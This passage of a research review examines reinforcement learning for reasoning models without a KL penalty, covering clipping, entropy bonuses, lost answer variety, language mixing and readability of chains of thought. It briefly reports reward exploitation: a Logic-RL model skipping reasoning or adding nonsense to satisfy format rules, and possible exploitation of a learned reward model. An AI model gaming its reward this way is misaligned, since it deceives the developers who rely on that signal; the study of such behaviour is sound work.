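Clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, explains much less of why models stay readable without a KL penalty. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its value under the model that generated the samples. When training takes only one step per batch, the model being updated is still the one that generated the samples, so clipping has no effect. Hu and colleagues took one step per batch, so clipping had practically no effect, yet their model stayed readable with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In the main experiments of Mao and colleagues, only about 0.24% of updates had any token exceed the limit.

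Where clipping does take effect, it can make collapse worse because it restricts rare tokens more than likely ones. With a 20% limit on increases, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which kept entropy higher. A useful token would need 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5 at the old limit and 16 at the new one.

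### What the models lose

Researchers usually measure lost variety by giving a model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
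|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is nine times better than the base model, but with a hundred attempts it solves half as many problems. Mao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that found this pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning improved results with few attempts, but the base model solved a broader set of problems with many. This is the most direct evidence that these recipes cause damage, and a benchmark that allows one attempt per question would measure only the improvement.

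Part of the base model's lead may be luck. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 attempts. A model that spreads its answers widely gets more questions right by luck than a model that repeats one answer. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because they have no short answer to guess. The comparison of one attempt with 256 by Kruszewski and colleagues on such proofs is therefore better evidence than the same comparison on contest answers.

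The other measurements are consistent with this pattern but are weaker evidence. The entropy curves of Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measure uncertainty about the next token, which can change while a model still uses several methods. A fall in entropy is also not always harmful, since a better model should be more certain. Liu and colleagues found that one setting raised entropy without improving results, so more randomness does not always help.

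It is less clear that the missing penalty caused the loss. Models trained with a KL penalty can also narrow, and comparisons of training with and without one report accuracy or token entropy, but not how many problems the model can solve given many attempts. An experiment could settle this by training the same model both ways to equal accuracy, then counting how many problems each version solves at least once in several hundred attempts.

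### Aiming at the filtered distribution

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski and colleagues address the loss of variety by defining the distribution they want before training. For each prompt, this target is π0 with the wrong answers filtered out, and they train the model to match it. Because the target is built from π0, they don't need a KL coefficient β.

The result depends on how the training measures the remaining distance. Suppose the target contains three correct solutions with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and compare two imperfect models:

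| Model | KL(π, π*) | KL(π*, π) |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the most common solution | 0.51 | infinite |
| Keeps all three in proportion but fails 10% of the time | infinite | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the first kind of distance, which, as noted earlier, allows solutions to be lost. The second kind allows some errors instead. Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, a family of measures with these two distances at its extremes. A developer can choose a value in between to trade accuracy on one attempt against coverage over many. On machine-checked proofs, the researchers report a better balance of accuracy and coverage than earlier methods achieved.

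For the second kind of distance, the program samples solutions from the current model and gives each correct one a weight of π*(x)/π(x). In the toy case, plain policy gradient left text B with 92% of the probability and text C with 7%, although the target shares are 67% and 33%. Under this rule, B would get a weight of about 0.7 and C about 4.8. An ordinary reward weights them equally, which lets the more probable text keep gaining probability.

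The method needs an estimate of Z for every prompt, which means sampling from the pretrained model before training. If π0 solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a thousand samples will contain no solution 37% of the time, and the program then has no target for that prompt.

A more serious objection is that the prior π0 may rarely show the habits a network needs to find right answers. Filtering for correct responses can multiply the share of any kind of response by at most 1/Z, where Z is the fraction of π0's responses that are correct. Suppose the pretrained model checks its work in 0.1% of its responses and answers 10% of the problems correctly. Even if every response with checking is correct, these responses can make up only 1% of the target. Yu and colleagues report that their model almost never checked or reconsidered its steps early in training and clearly did so later. If that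 habit made the model accurate, a target that preserves the original odds would have kept it rare, and a strong KL penalty would also have discouraged it. The filtered distribution is perfectly accurate in principle, but a network can match it only by finding the right answers, and it may need such habits to do so.

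## Experiments that use an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty

In theory, an entropy bonus without a KL penalty spreads probability onto junk tokens. In experiments on many reasoning models, this happened when the bonus was strong. The small coefficients that most researchers use have little effect. The same intermediate coefficient can leave a model too certain on one dataset and too random on another.

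### One coefficient, two datasets

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning models. Mistral tried both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and the paper explains why the final recipe uses neither.

In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell despite the bonus when the training problems were all mathematics. With the same coefficient on a mix of mathematics and code, entropy rose far too high. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases. It kept entropy up on mathematics and allowed it to decline on the mixture.

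Rastogi and colleagues plotted the entropy of these runs but did not give the coefficient, the accuracy or any sample text. The runs show that the bonus is hard to control, but they don't show whether the high-entropy model wrote junk.

They had other reasons for dropping the KL penalty. They argue that a reasoning model moves far from π0 anyway, and that the penalty requires a second copy of the model for comparison. They found that the penalty "primarily hinders training". They also tried using a moving average of the model's own weights as the reference, but this average moves with the model and so is not a prior. They reported neither β nor any measurements for the KL runs, so it is unclear whether a β as small as the one in *Scaling Up RL*, which preserved some entropy, would also have hindered training.

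Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the larger model, Magistral Medium, improved from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024. But in early experiments the responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The responses were coherent, but users would not want them. The researchers translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. A KL penalty would also discourage this mixing if π0 rarely does it, and nobody would have to notice the problem first.

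### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping uses the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the response. If A is the response's reward minus the average for its group, the objective for each token is

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A),

where clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between the two limits. For a response that beat the average, raising the token's probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε_high, and then has no further effect. For a response below the average, lowering the probability helps until ρ reaches 1 − ε_low.

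The lower and upper clipping limits, ε_low and ε_high, are commonly both 0.2. Mistral's researchers kept ε_high between 0.26 and 0.28, adjusting it during training to hold entropy steady. They used 0.3 for a smaller model that was first trained on Magistral Medium's reasoning and had much lower entropy.

Mistral's trainer takes one step per batch, which would normally leave clipping without effect. But the programs that generate responses keep running while the weights change, so many responses come from slightly older weights. As a result, ρ differs from 1 and clipping has an effect.

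Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why clipping limits affect entropy even when the reward is random. Without clipping, updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel on average. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, updates can only lower it, so it tends to fall back. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, updates can only raise it, so it tends to recover.

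Tokens whose probabilities change by 20% or more are mostly unlikely ones, since a token at 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. The upper limit therefore returns rare tokens to their low probabilities, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit restores the probabilities of rare tokens that have fallen, which raises it. Exceptions are possible in theory, but the measurements by Park and colleagues on small Qwen and Llama models always fit this pattern.

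The experiments used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. With random rewards and equal upper and lower limits, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The next experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school word problems with real rewards and no upper limit. Entropy fell when ε_low was 0.2, stayed balanced at 0.15, and exploded when ε_low was too low. Entropy can therefore explode without an entropy bonus.

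Average accuracy over eight attempts was similar across the settings. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeded fell during training with the standard limits, but not when entropy was maintained. This result is better evidence about variety than an entropy curve, though the researchers did not assess the text itself.

### Why a fixed coefficient suits one dataset and not another

Rastogi and colleagues do not explain why the same bonus had such different effects on the two datasets. A likely reason is that the coefficient is the same for every problem, while how strongly the reward changes the model depends on how often the model succeeds.

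Suppose that at some position one token is right and 150,000 are junk, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, and β = 0.001. Under the usual per-token bonus, the right token gets more than half the probability only if a junk token would lower the chance of success by more than 1.2 percentage points. The right token gets 99.97% if a junk token lowers that chance by two points, but only 0.1% if it lowers it by half a point. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, no token can lower the chance of success by more than one point, so the bonus would eventually outweigh the reward at every position.

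Code probably included more problems of this kind. Rastogi and colleagues note that competitive programming gives sparse rewards, and that they often had to discard code responses because their scores did not differ enough. They also rescaled the rewards in each batch, but this changes the reward's effect by the same factor on every problem, so the effect is still weaker on hard problems than on easy ones.

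An increase in entropy can also cause a further increase, because more random text leads to more wrong answers, which weaken the push from the reward. This may explain why, when Shen used a fixed coefficient, entropy was stable early on but began to swing widely after about 200 steps, while accuracy stopped improving.

### Junk from the rest of the vocabulary

The result closest to the theory comes from *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They show that an entropy bonus with β = 0.05 can push a model to the uniform distribution. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.9 nats per token, at which it generates random tokens. Normally, fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million, so nearly the whole vocabulary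 is in the low-probability tail.

Hu and colleagues attribute the instability to this tail. Their measure sums |1 + ln π| over the unlikely tokens, and the huge total overstates the danger early in training, when the bonus barely pushes tokens that are still very unlikely. At an entropy of 0.5 nats, 150,000 tail tokens with a probability of 10^−10 each together get a push about 370 times weaker than the push on a single alternative with a probability of 0.05. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a diagnostic and not the actual update.

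Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested whether long answers make the problem worse. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being junk, the chance that a text contains no junk is 97% at 32 tokens, 60% at 512 tokens and 0.03% at 8,192 tokens. These figures are a worst case, since a model can sometimes recover from a bad token.

One experiment used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no KL penalty and different limits on answer length. The tasks included Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 cut Countdown accuracy by 30 points when answers were limited to 32 tokens. At a limit of 512 tokens, it cut accuracy by 64.1 points, from a baseline of 64.12% to almost zero.

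Entropy bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped when the limit on answer length was short. On competition mathematics, every coefficient hurt once answers could reach 4,096 tokens. Huang and colleagues tracked accuracy and the model's confidence but did not measure fluency. Degenerate text could explain the near-zero accuracy, but a model that only broke the required answer format would also score zero.

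### Restricted and adaptive bonuses

One remedy is to reward entropy only among plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues limit the bonus to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99, the rule from nucleus sampling, and Shen limits it to a fixed share of the vocabulary. The table gives accuracy in percent. Shen's figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, from each method's checkpoint with the best test score.

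| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B, mathematics | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Shen, 1.5B, pretrained on mathematics | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, 1.5B, distilled | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

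The plain bonus never changed accuracy by more than a point, while Shen's restricted bonus raised it by 0.8 to 2.9 points. The restricted bonus also had an adjustable coefficient, which may account for some of the gain.

In Huang and colleagues' smaller model, the average probability of the most likely token on mathematics rose to about 0.99 without an entropy bonus and stayed near 0.92 with the restricted bonus.

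Huang and colleagues also trained on human preferences, using a learned reward model. The restricted bonus raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88, near the top of the reward model's range of −3.5 to 4.0. The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so the scores can't show whether the answers were excellent or the model had learned to exploit the reward model. Huang and colleagues treated the reward as the true objective and did not study reward hacking.

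A second remedy adjusts the coefficient during training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one version, in which the coefficient starts at zero and changes in steps of 0.005, and the bonus applies only when entropy is at or below 0.2. In the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-OR1 mathematics model, entropy generally stayed above 0.2 while accuracy on AIME 2024 improved steadily.

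Shen keeps entropy within a band by raising the coefficient when entropy falls below the band and lowering it when entropy rises above. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) also sets a separate coefficient for each problem according to its difficulty. It takes its entropy target from the model's entropy at the start of the run, so the target reflects how random π0 was but not which texts π0 would write.

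Shen also tested his restricted bonus with a fixed coefficient. Entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the responses grew longer and repeated reasoning patterns. The test score was similar to that of the run with an adjustable coefficient, so the problem was not visible from accuracy alone. As the theory predicts, limiting the bonus to plausible tokens did not prevent repetition.

In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". They add a capped entropy term to the credit for each sampled token, and training treats the term as a constant instead of trying to increase it. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, the term therefore does not directly raise the probability of tokens the model never samples.

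Hu and colleagues try to separate variety between answers from randomness within them. For half of the responses, they add a line to the prompt that tells the model to choose a random seed and gives a number such as 7. They reward entropy mildly on ordinary prompts and penalize it on the seeded ones, so that different seeds lead to different approaches and the model writes each one confidently.

They compared this method with plain GRPO and their own rerun of Skywork's adaptive bonus on three 7-billion-parameter models, measuring average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

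| Starting model | GRPO | Adaptive bonus | Seeded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, pretrained | 41.2 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5, pretrained on mathematics | 45.0 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |

The adaptive bonus lowered accuracy on the first model and raised it on the other two, so its effect still depends on the starting model.

### Entropy and accuracy

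The studies that add a bonus assume that a model needs entropy to keep improving. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the main evidence. Without any entropy control, entropy fell sharply early in training and performance levelled off. They fitted the relationship

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

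The fit alone does not show that running out of entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned all it can from its training problems would also be accurate and certain. If the curve were a fixed law, keeping entropy high would keep performance low.

Their methods broke that pattern. Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it raises the probability of unlikely ones, so they limited how much training could change the tokens that contribute most to the fall. One method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to those tokens. It measures the penalty against the model just before the update rather than against π0, so the penalty doesn't supply a prior.

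verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library, gives results for this method. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with GRPO.

Other groups got mixed results with KL-Cov. On the five benchmarks that verl shares with Hu and colleagues, verl's results for the 7-billion-parameter model average 41.0% for GRPO and 43.2% for KL-Cov, while Hu and colleagues got 41.2% for GRPO and 39.3% for KL-Cov. Huang and colleagues, who used PPO, found gains of 0.3 to 2.4 points on mathematics and Countdown. A gain of a point or two can therefore disappear or reverse in another group's setup.

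### Token entropy and the variety of whole answers

Most of these studies measure the average entropy of the next token, which can be a misleading measure of variety. A model that samples evenly among eight solution methods with its first token, then writes 1,000 tokens with no further randomness, has an average entropy of about 0.002 nats per token. A model that always uses the same method but varies its wording by 0.2 nats at every token has an average about 100 times higher.

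An entropy floor like Skywork's 0.2 nats can therefore preserve variety in wording, variety in methods, or noise. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines how entropy relates to the diversity of responses. It also reports that models whose entropy collapsed further were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence predicted less accurately whether they were right.

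Allowing several attempts per problem tests more directly whether the method widens the range of answers. In programming tests by Hu and colleagues on the distilled Qwen model, the seeded method beat GRPO by 3.2 points with one attempt but by only 1.8 with eight. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better single answers rather than a wider range of them.

Results from majority voting, which helps most when a model's wrong answers are scattered, also hint at a loss of variety. In *Magistral*, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 90.0% with a majority vote over 64. After reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, it scored 70.7% with one attempt and 83.3% with the vote. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the fall in the voting score amounts to two questions.

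### The two terms side by side

The GPT-2 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is still the clearest comparison of an entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Only the KL penalty kept the text readable, although the reward was unusually easy to exploit. The table covers only training for reasoning, and a dash means that a search found no result for that comparison.

| Outcome | Entropy bonus | KL penalty toward π0 |
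|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Fell on mathematics and exploded on mathematics plus code in *Magistral*; reached the maximum at β = 0.05 for Hu and colleagues | Fell less than without the penalty at β = 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL* |
| Fluency, as researchers described it | Repeated reasoning patterns for Shen; largely meaningless tokens under a strong bonus in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* | Repeated answers during one stage of *Scaling Up RL* |
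| Fluency, measured by perplexity or human raters | — | — |
| Accuracy | Little change at small coefficients and near zero at 0.01 on long Countdown answers for Huang and colleagues | Lower in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*; stalled in Skywork's test |
| Problems solved in many attempts | Higher with an adaptive bonus in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* | — |

The entries come from different models, datasets and coefficients, so a difference between the columns may not come from the terms themselves. Also, most tests of the KL penalties measured accuracy, which is what a limit on movement away from π0 is most likely to reduce. Perplexity under π0 would be the easiest missing measurement to add, because researchers could calculate it from saved responses without training another model.

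## What released models show

Released models come from much larger training runs than the controlled experiments above, but nobody varied the KL term to produce them. Some reasoning models write chains of thought that mix languages or are hard to follow, which may be a form of text degeneration. Many chat models give fluent answers that barely differ from one attempt to the next, which is distribution collapse without degeneration.

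### DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, directly from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example answers. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but the reasoning text had "poor readability" and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the required format, with the reasoning inside set tags. It did not depend on the language or clarity of the reasoning.

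R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty weighted at 0.001. But DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured divergence from the pretrained model for only the first 4% of the 10,400-step run. DeepSeek says this balanced stable training with room to explore. It also put the KL term in the loss instead of the reward, reasoning that a penalty summed over tokens may discourage long responses. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Hu and colleagues compared with their own had the same settings, so they compared a weak penalty, with a frequently replaced reference model, to no penalty.

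A penalty this weak could hardly have stopped the language mixing even with a fixed reference. Suppose V3-Base would switch from English to Chinese in one of every 1,000 solutions, and the trained model switches in all of them. The switch adds 6.9 nats of KL, which at a weight of 0.001 lowers the reward by about 0.007. Training would still favor switching if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points, given GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Continuing in Chinese would then add little KL, as continued silence did for Cohen and colleagues.

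To build DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general users, DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. It used those examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more, and trained on the results before reinforcement learning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually got worse without this reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were similar and coding scores were slightly lower.

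The extra reward stopped the mixing in that test, but a stronger KL penalty might have worked too, so the result does not show what originally caused the mixing. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in a later stage of R1's training because higher values produced incoherent text.

### How often reasoning models switch languages

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave each model the MATH500 problems in English and Chinese and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas and code. English prompts produced almost no switching, so the table covers only the Chinese prompts.

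| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
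| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the most probable next token. The ranking also depends on the measure, because R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the wrong language than R1 did.

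The pretrained models also switched languages, so a KL penalty toward them would still allow some mixing. V3-Base switched more than R1-Zero on every measure, but Li and colleagues discount the V3-Base figures because the model often produced irrelevant text and failed to stop.

They identify reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the stage that causes language mixing. In a separate test, they found that mixing increased with the number of training steps in a smaller model. Responses that switched languages scored better than other responses to the same prompt, so GRPO reinforced them. This explanation requires only a reward for correct answers and a reference that does not strongly discourage switching.

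Supervised training can also increase language mixing. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, detected the language of each line and calculated the entropy of the mix. On logic puzzles in six languages, the average entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. DeepSeek used only supervised training to make that version, so the increase did not come directly from reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The model may have learned to mix languages from R1's output.

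Wang and colleagues found that the final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt, even when the reasoning did not. They attribute this to training signals that focus on the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. They analyzed only responses that reached a final answer, so their results exclude cases where a model never stopped reasoning.

### Whether mixing harms the answers

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 English-language logic puzzles. Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. Chinese words gradually appeared in the model's reasoning, and responses containing certain Chinese words generally received lower rewards. The researchers conclude that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability".

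The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that mixing increases with problem difficulty, and models also answer harder problems wrong more often. Difficulty alone could therefore explain the link that Xie and colleagues saw. Like DeepSeek, they used a KL loss, probably with a weight of 0.001, so their model is another example of mixing with a weak penalty. They also report that removing the KL constraint sometimes helped, especially when the starting model was strong.

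Under early versions of the format rules in Xie and colleagues' reward, the model skipped its reasoning, repeated the question or added irrelevant nonsense to the answer. They tightened the rules each time until they considered the reward nearly impossible to exploit. The final answer was a list of who was a knight and who was a knave, and this fixed form kept it readable whatever happened in the reasoning.

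Experiments that forced a model to use one language give mixed results. Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning only in Latin or Chinese characters improved accuracy on puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For Hindi, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. These results suggest that a model's proficiency in a language matters more than whether it uses only one. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that denser language switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

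Language mixing is a doubtful example of text degeneration. Using the English word "undefined" in the middle of Chinese reasoning is unusual, but it can be precise and easy for a bilingual reader to follow. Li and colleagues note that the word takes one token in English and two in Chinese.

### Scoring the readability of reasoning

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested readability more broadly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model scored reasoning from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the prompt. They first checked the rater on deliberately damaged text, such as reasoning with words replaced by nonsense, and its scores fell sharply.

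They then scored the reasoning of five released models on hard questions, including AIME and GPQA. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum. They do not say how many responses they scored.

| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as rater | Gemini 2.5 Flash as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
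| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rater, scored no response below 2. If the averages weight every response equally, between 1.6% and 3.2% of R1's responses scored below the maximum, as did between about 5% and 11% of Qwen3's. The problems it noted were mostly repetitive or convoluted reasoning, and only R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

These high scores don't rule out degeneration elsewhere. Emmons and colleagues scored only responses with correct answers, because a model that fails a hard question often writes confused or cut-off reasoning. Yu and colleagues saw gibberish during the training in *DAPO* in overlong responses, which are less likely to be correct. The benchmarks are also in English, where Li and colleagues found no language switching by R1. Emmons and colleagues warn that their measure may overestimate how well people can monitor a model in practice.

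Reasoning can also be easy to read but hard for a weaker model to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 models on three tasks, then measured how well weaker models finished the task when given part of each text. Reasoning from the most accurate models and from the most efficient ones helped least. These models probably skip steps that a weaker model needs, though their sentences could still be grammatical. Roytburg and colleagues also found that open-source reward models' scores did not track how much the reasoning helped weaker models, so training on those scores might not make it more helpful to them.

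Language mixing can arise for reasons unrelated to a missing KL penalty. Rewards for correct answers and format don't constrain the wording of the reasoning. Longer responses give a model more chances to switch languages, and Li and colleagues found that the rate of switching per token also rose slightly with length. DeepSeek attributes the mixing partly to V3-Base, whose pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English.

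### Fluent answers that are all alike

Sameness is easiest to see when a request has many good answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compares released versions of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised training on instructions and answers, the second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of ranked answers, and the third is reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

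The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from every version of the model. A separate model converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. After supervised training, most prompts had an average above 0.7, and the answers read like paraphrases of each other. The two later stages raised the average only modestly.

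These prompts overstate how similar models' answers usually are, because earlier work had found that models answer them similarly. The absolute figure is also hard to interpret, since even varied answers to one question share a topic. Comparing training stages is more informative. Much of the similarity was present before any reinforcement learning, so removing the KL penalty from that stage cannot have caused that part.

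Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the supervised examples had introduced it. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the test topics, and asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. On four topics, the model clearly favored one image, such as time as a river.

Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When they added the metaphor the model already favored, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the outputs, depending on the topic. The sixth most common metaphor appeared in only 1% to 12% after it was added. Adding an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that supervised training can reveal and amplify sameness but cannot introduce it.

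That is too strong, because the sandwich image did take hold once it appeared five to seven times in the training data. Real supervised datasets are far larger and could repeat a phrase or idea that often. But Fortier and colleagues also found that pretrained models, given suitable prompts, converge on their preferred images without further training. If so, the prior is already narrow once the prompt asks for an assistant's answer, and a KL penalty would keep it narrow.

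A KL penalty also does little to stop an already common answer from becoming even more common. If one image goes from 48% to 92% of the answers and the others keep their relative proportions, the KL is only 0.45 nats. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of about 0.05 per answer would offset the penalty.

DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty toward the model it starts from. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that model had already been through supervised training, so the reference distribution was narrow too. Fortier and colleagues group their results by training stage, not by KL weight, so their data cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have kept the answers more varied.

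Other researchers attribute more of the collapse to later training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one model family from pretraining through the same three stages and reports that post-training compresses the themes, emotions and style of its fiction. It also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data, not pretraining text. It cites another argument that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. If they do, an accurate reward model would favor familiar answers, and even the exact posterior would be narrower than π0. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues had linked both instruction tuning and reward-based tuning to collapse.

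Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in pretraining text does not by itself predict whether a model will favor it. The preference could also come from other sources, including text written by earlier chatbots. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. A pretrained model can therefore learn an assistant's habits before any post-training.

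Causes are also hard to identify when comparing many models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examines how much 105 language models agree in their choice of answers. Agreement between models from different developers could come from shared web text, similar preference data, or training on one another's outputs. A missing KL penalty could also contribute, because plain policy gradient tends to amplify whichever answer is already most common, and models pretrained on similar text may start with the same most common answer.

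### What developers could disclose

Released models alone cannot show whether the KL term caused either pattern. They also differ in data, rewards, length limits and training stages, any of which could produce mixed languages or similar answers. The cause is unclear even for R1-Zero, whose developer published its KL weight, because no second run differed only in that term.

| Disclosure | What it would help to show |
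|---|---|
| The KL weight and the scale of the reward | How much reward the model had to gain to move one nat |
| The reference model and how often it changed | Whether the penalty still referred to the pretrained model |
| The KL from the pretrained model after each stage | When the model moved, and how far |
| Checkpoints after each stage | When language mixing or sameness first appeared |
| Many answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint | Whether variety fell while the text stayed fluent |
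| A matching run with a different KL term | Whether the KL term made the difference |

When a developer releases the weights of both a trained model and its base, outsiders can estimate how far training moved the model. For example, they could sample reasoning from R1-Zero, calculate its probability under both R1-Zero and V3-Base, and estimate the KL divergence between the two. This would not show whether a KL penalty against a fixed reference model would have kept R1-Zero's reasoning readable.

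Answering that question would take another training run. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Repeating the run with the reference fixed at V3-Base would cost about the same. A second repeat with no KL term would separate the effect of the weak penalty from the effect of replacing its reference.
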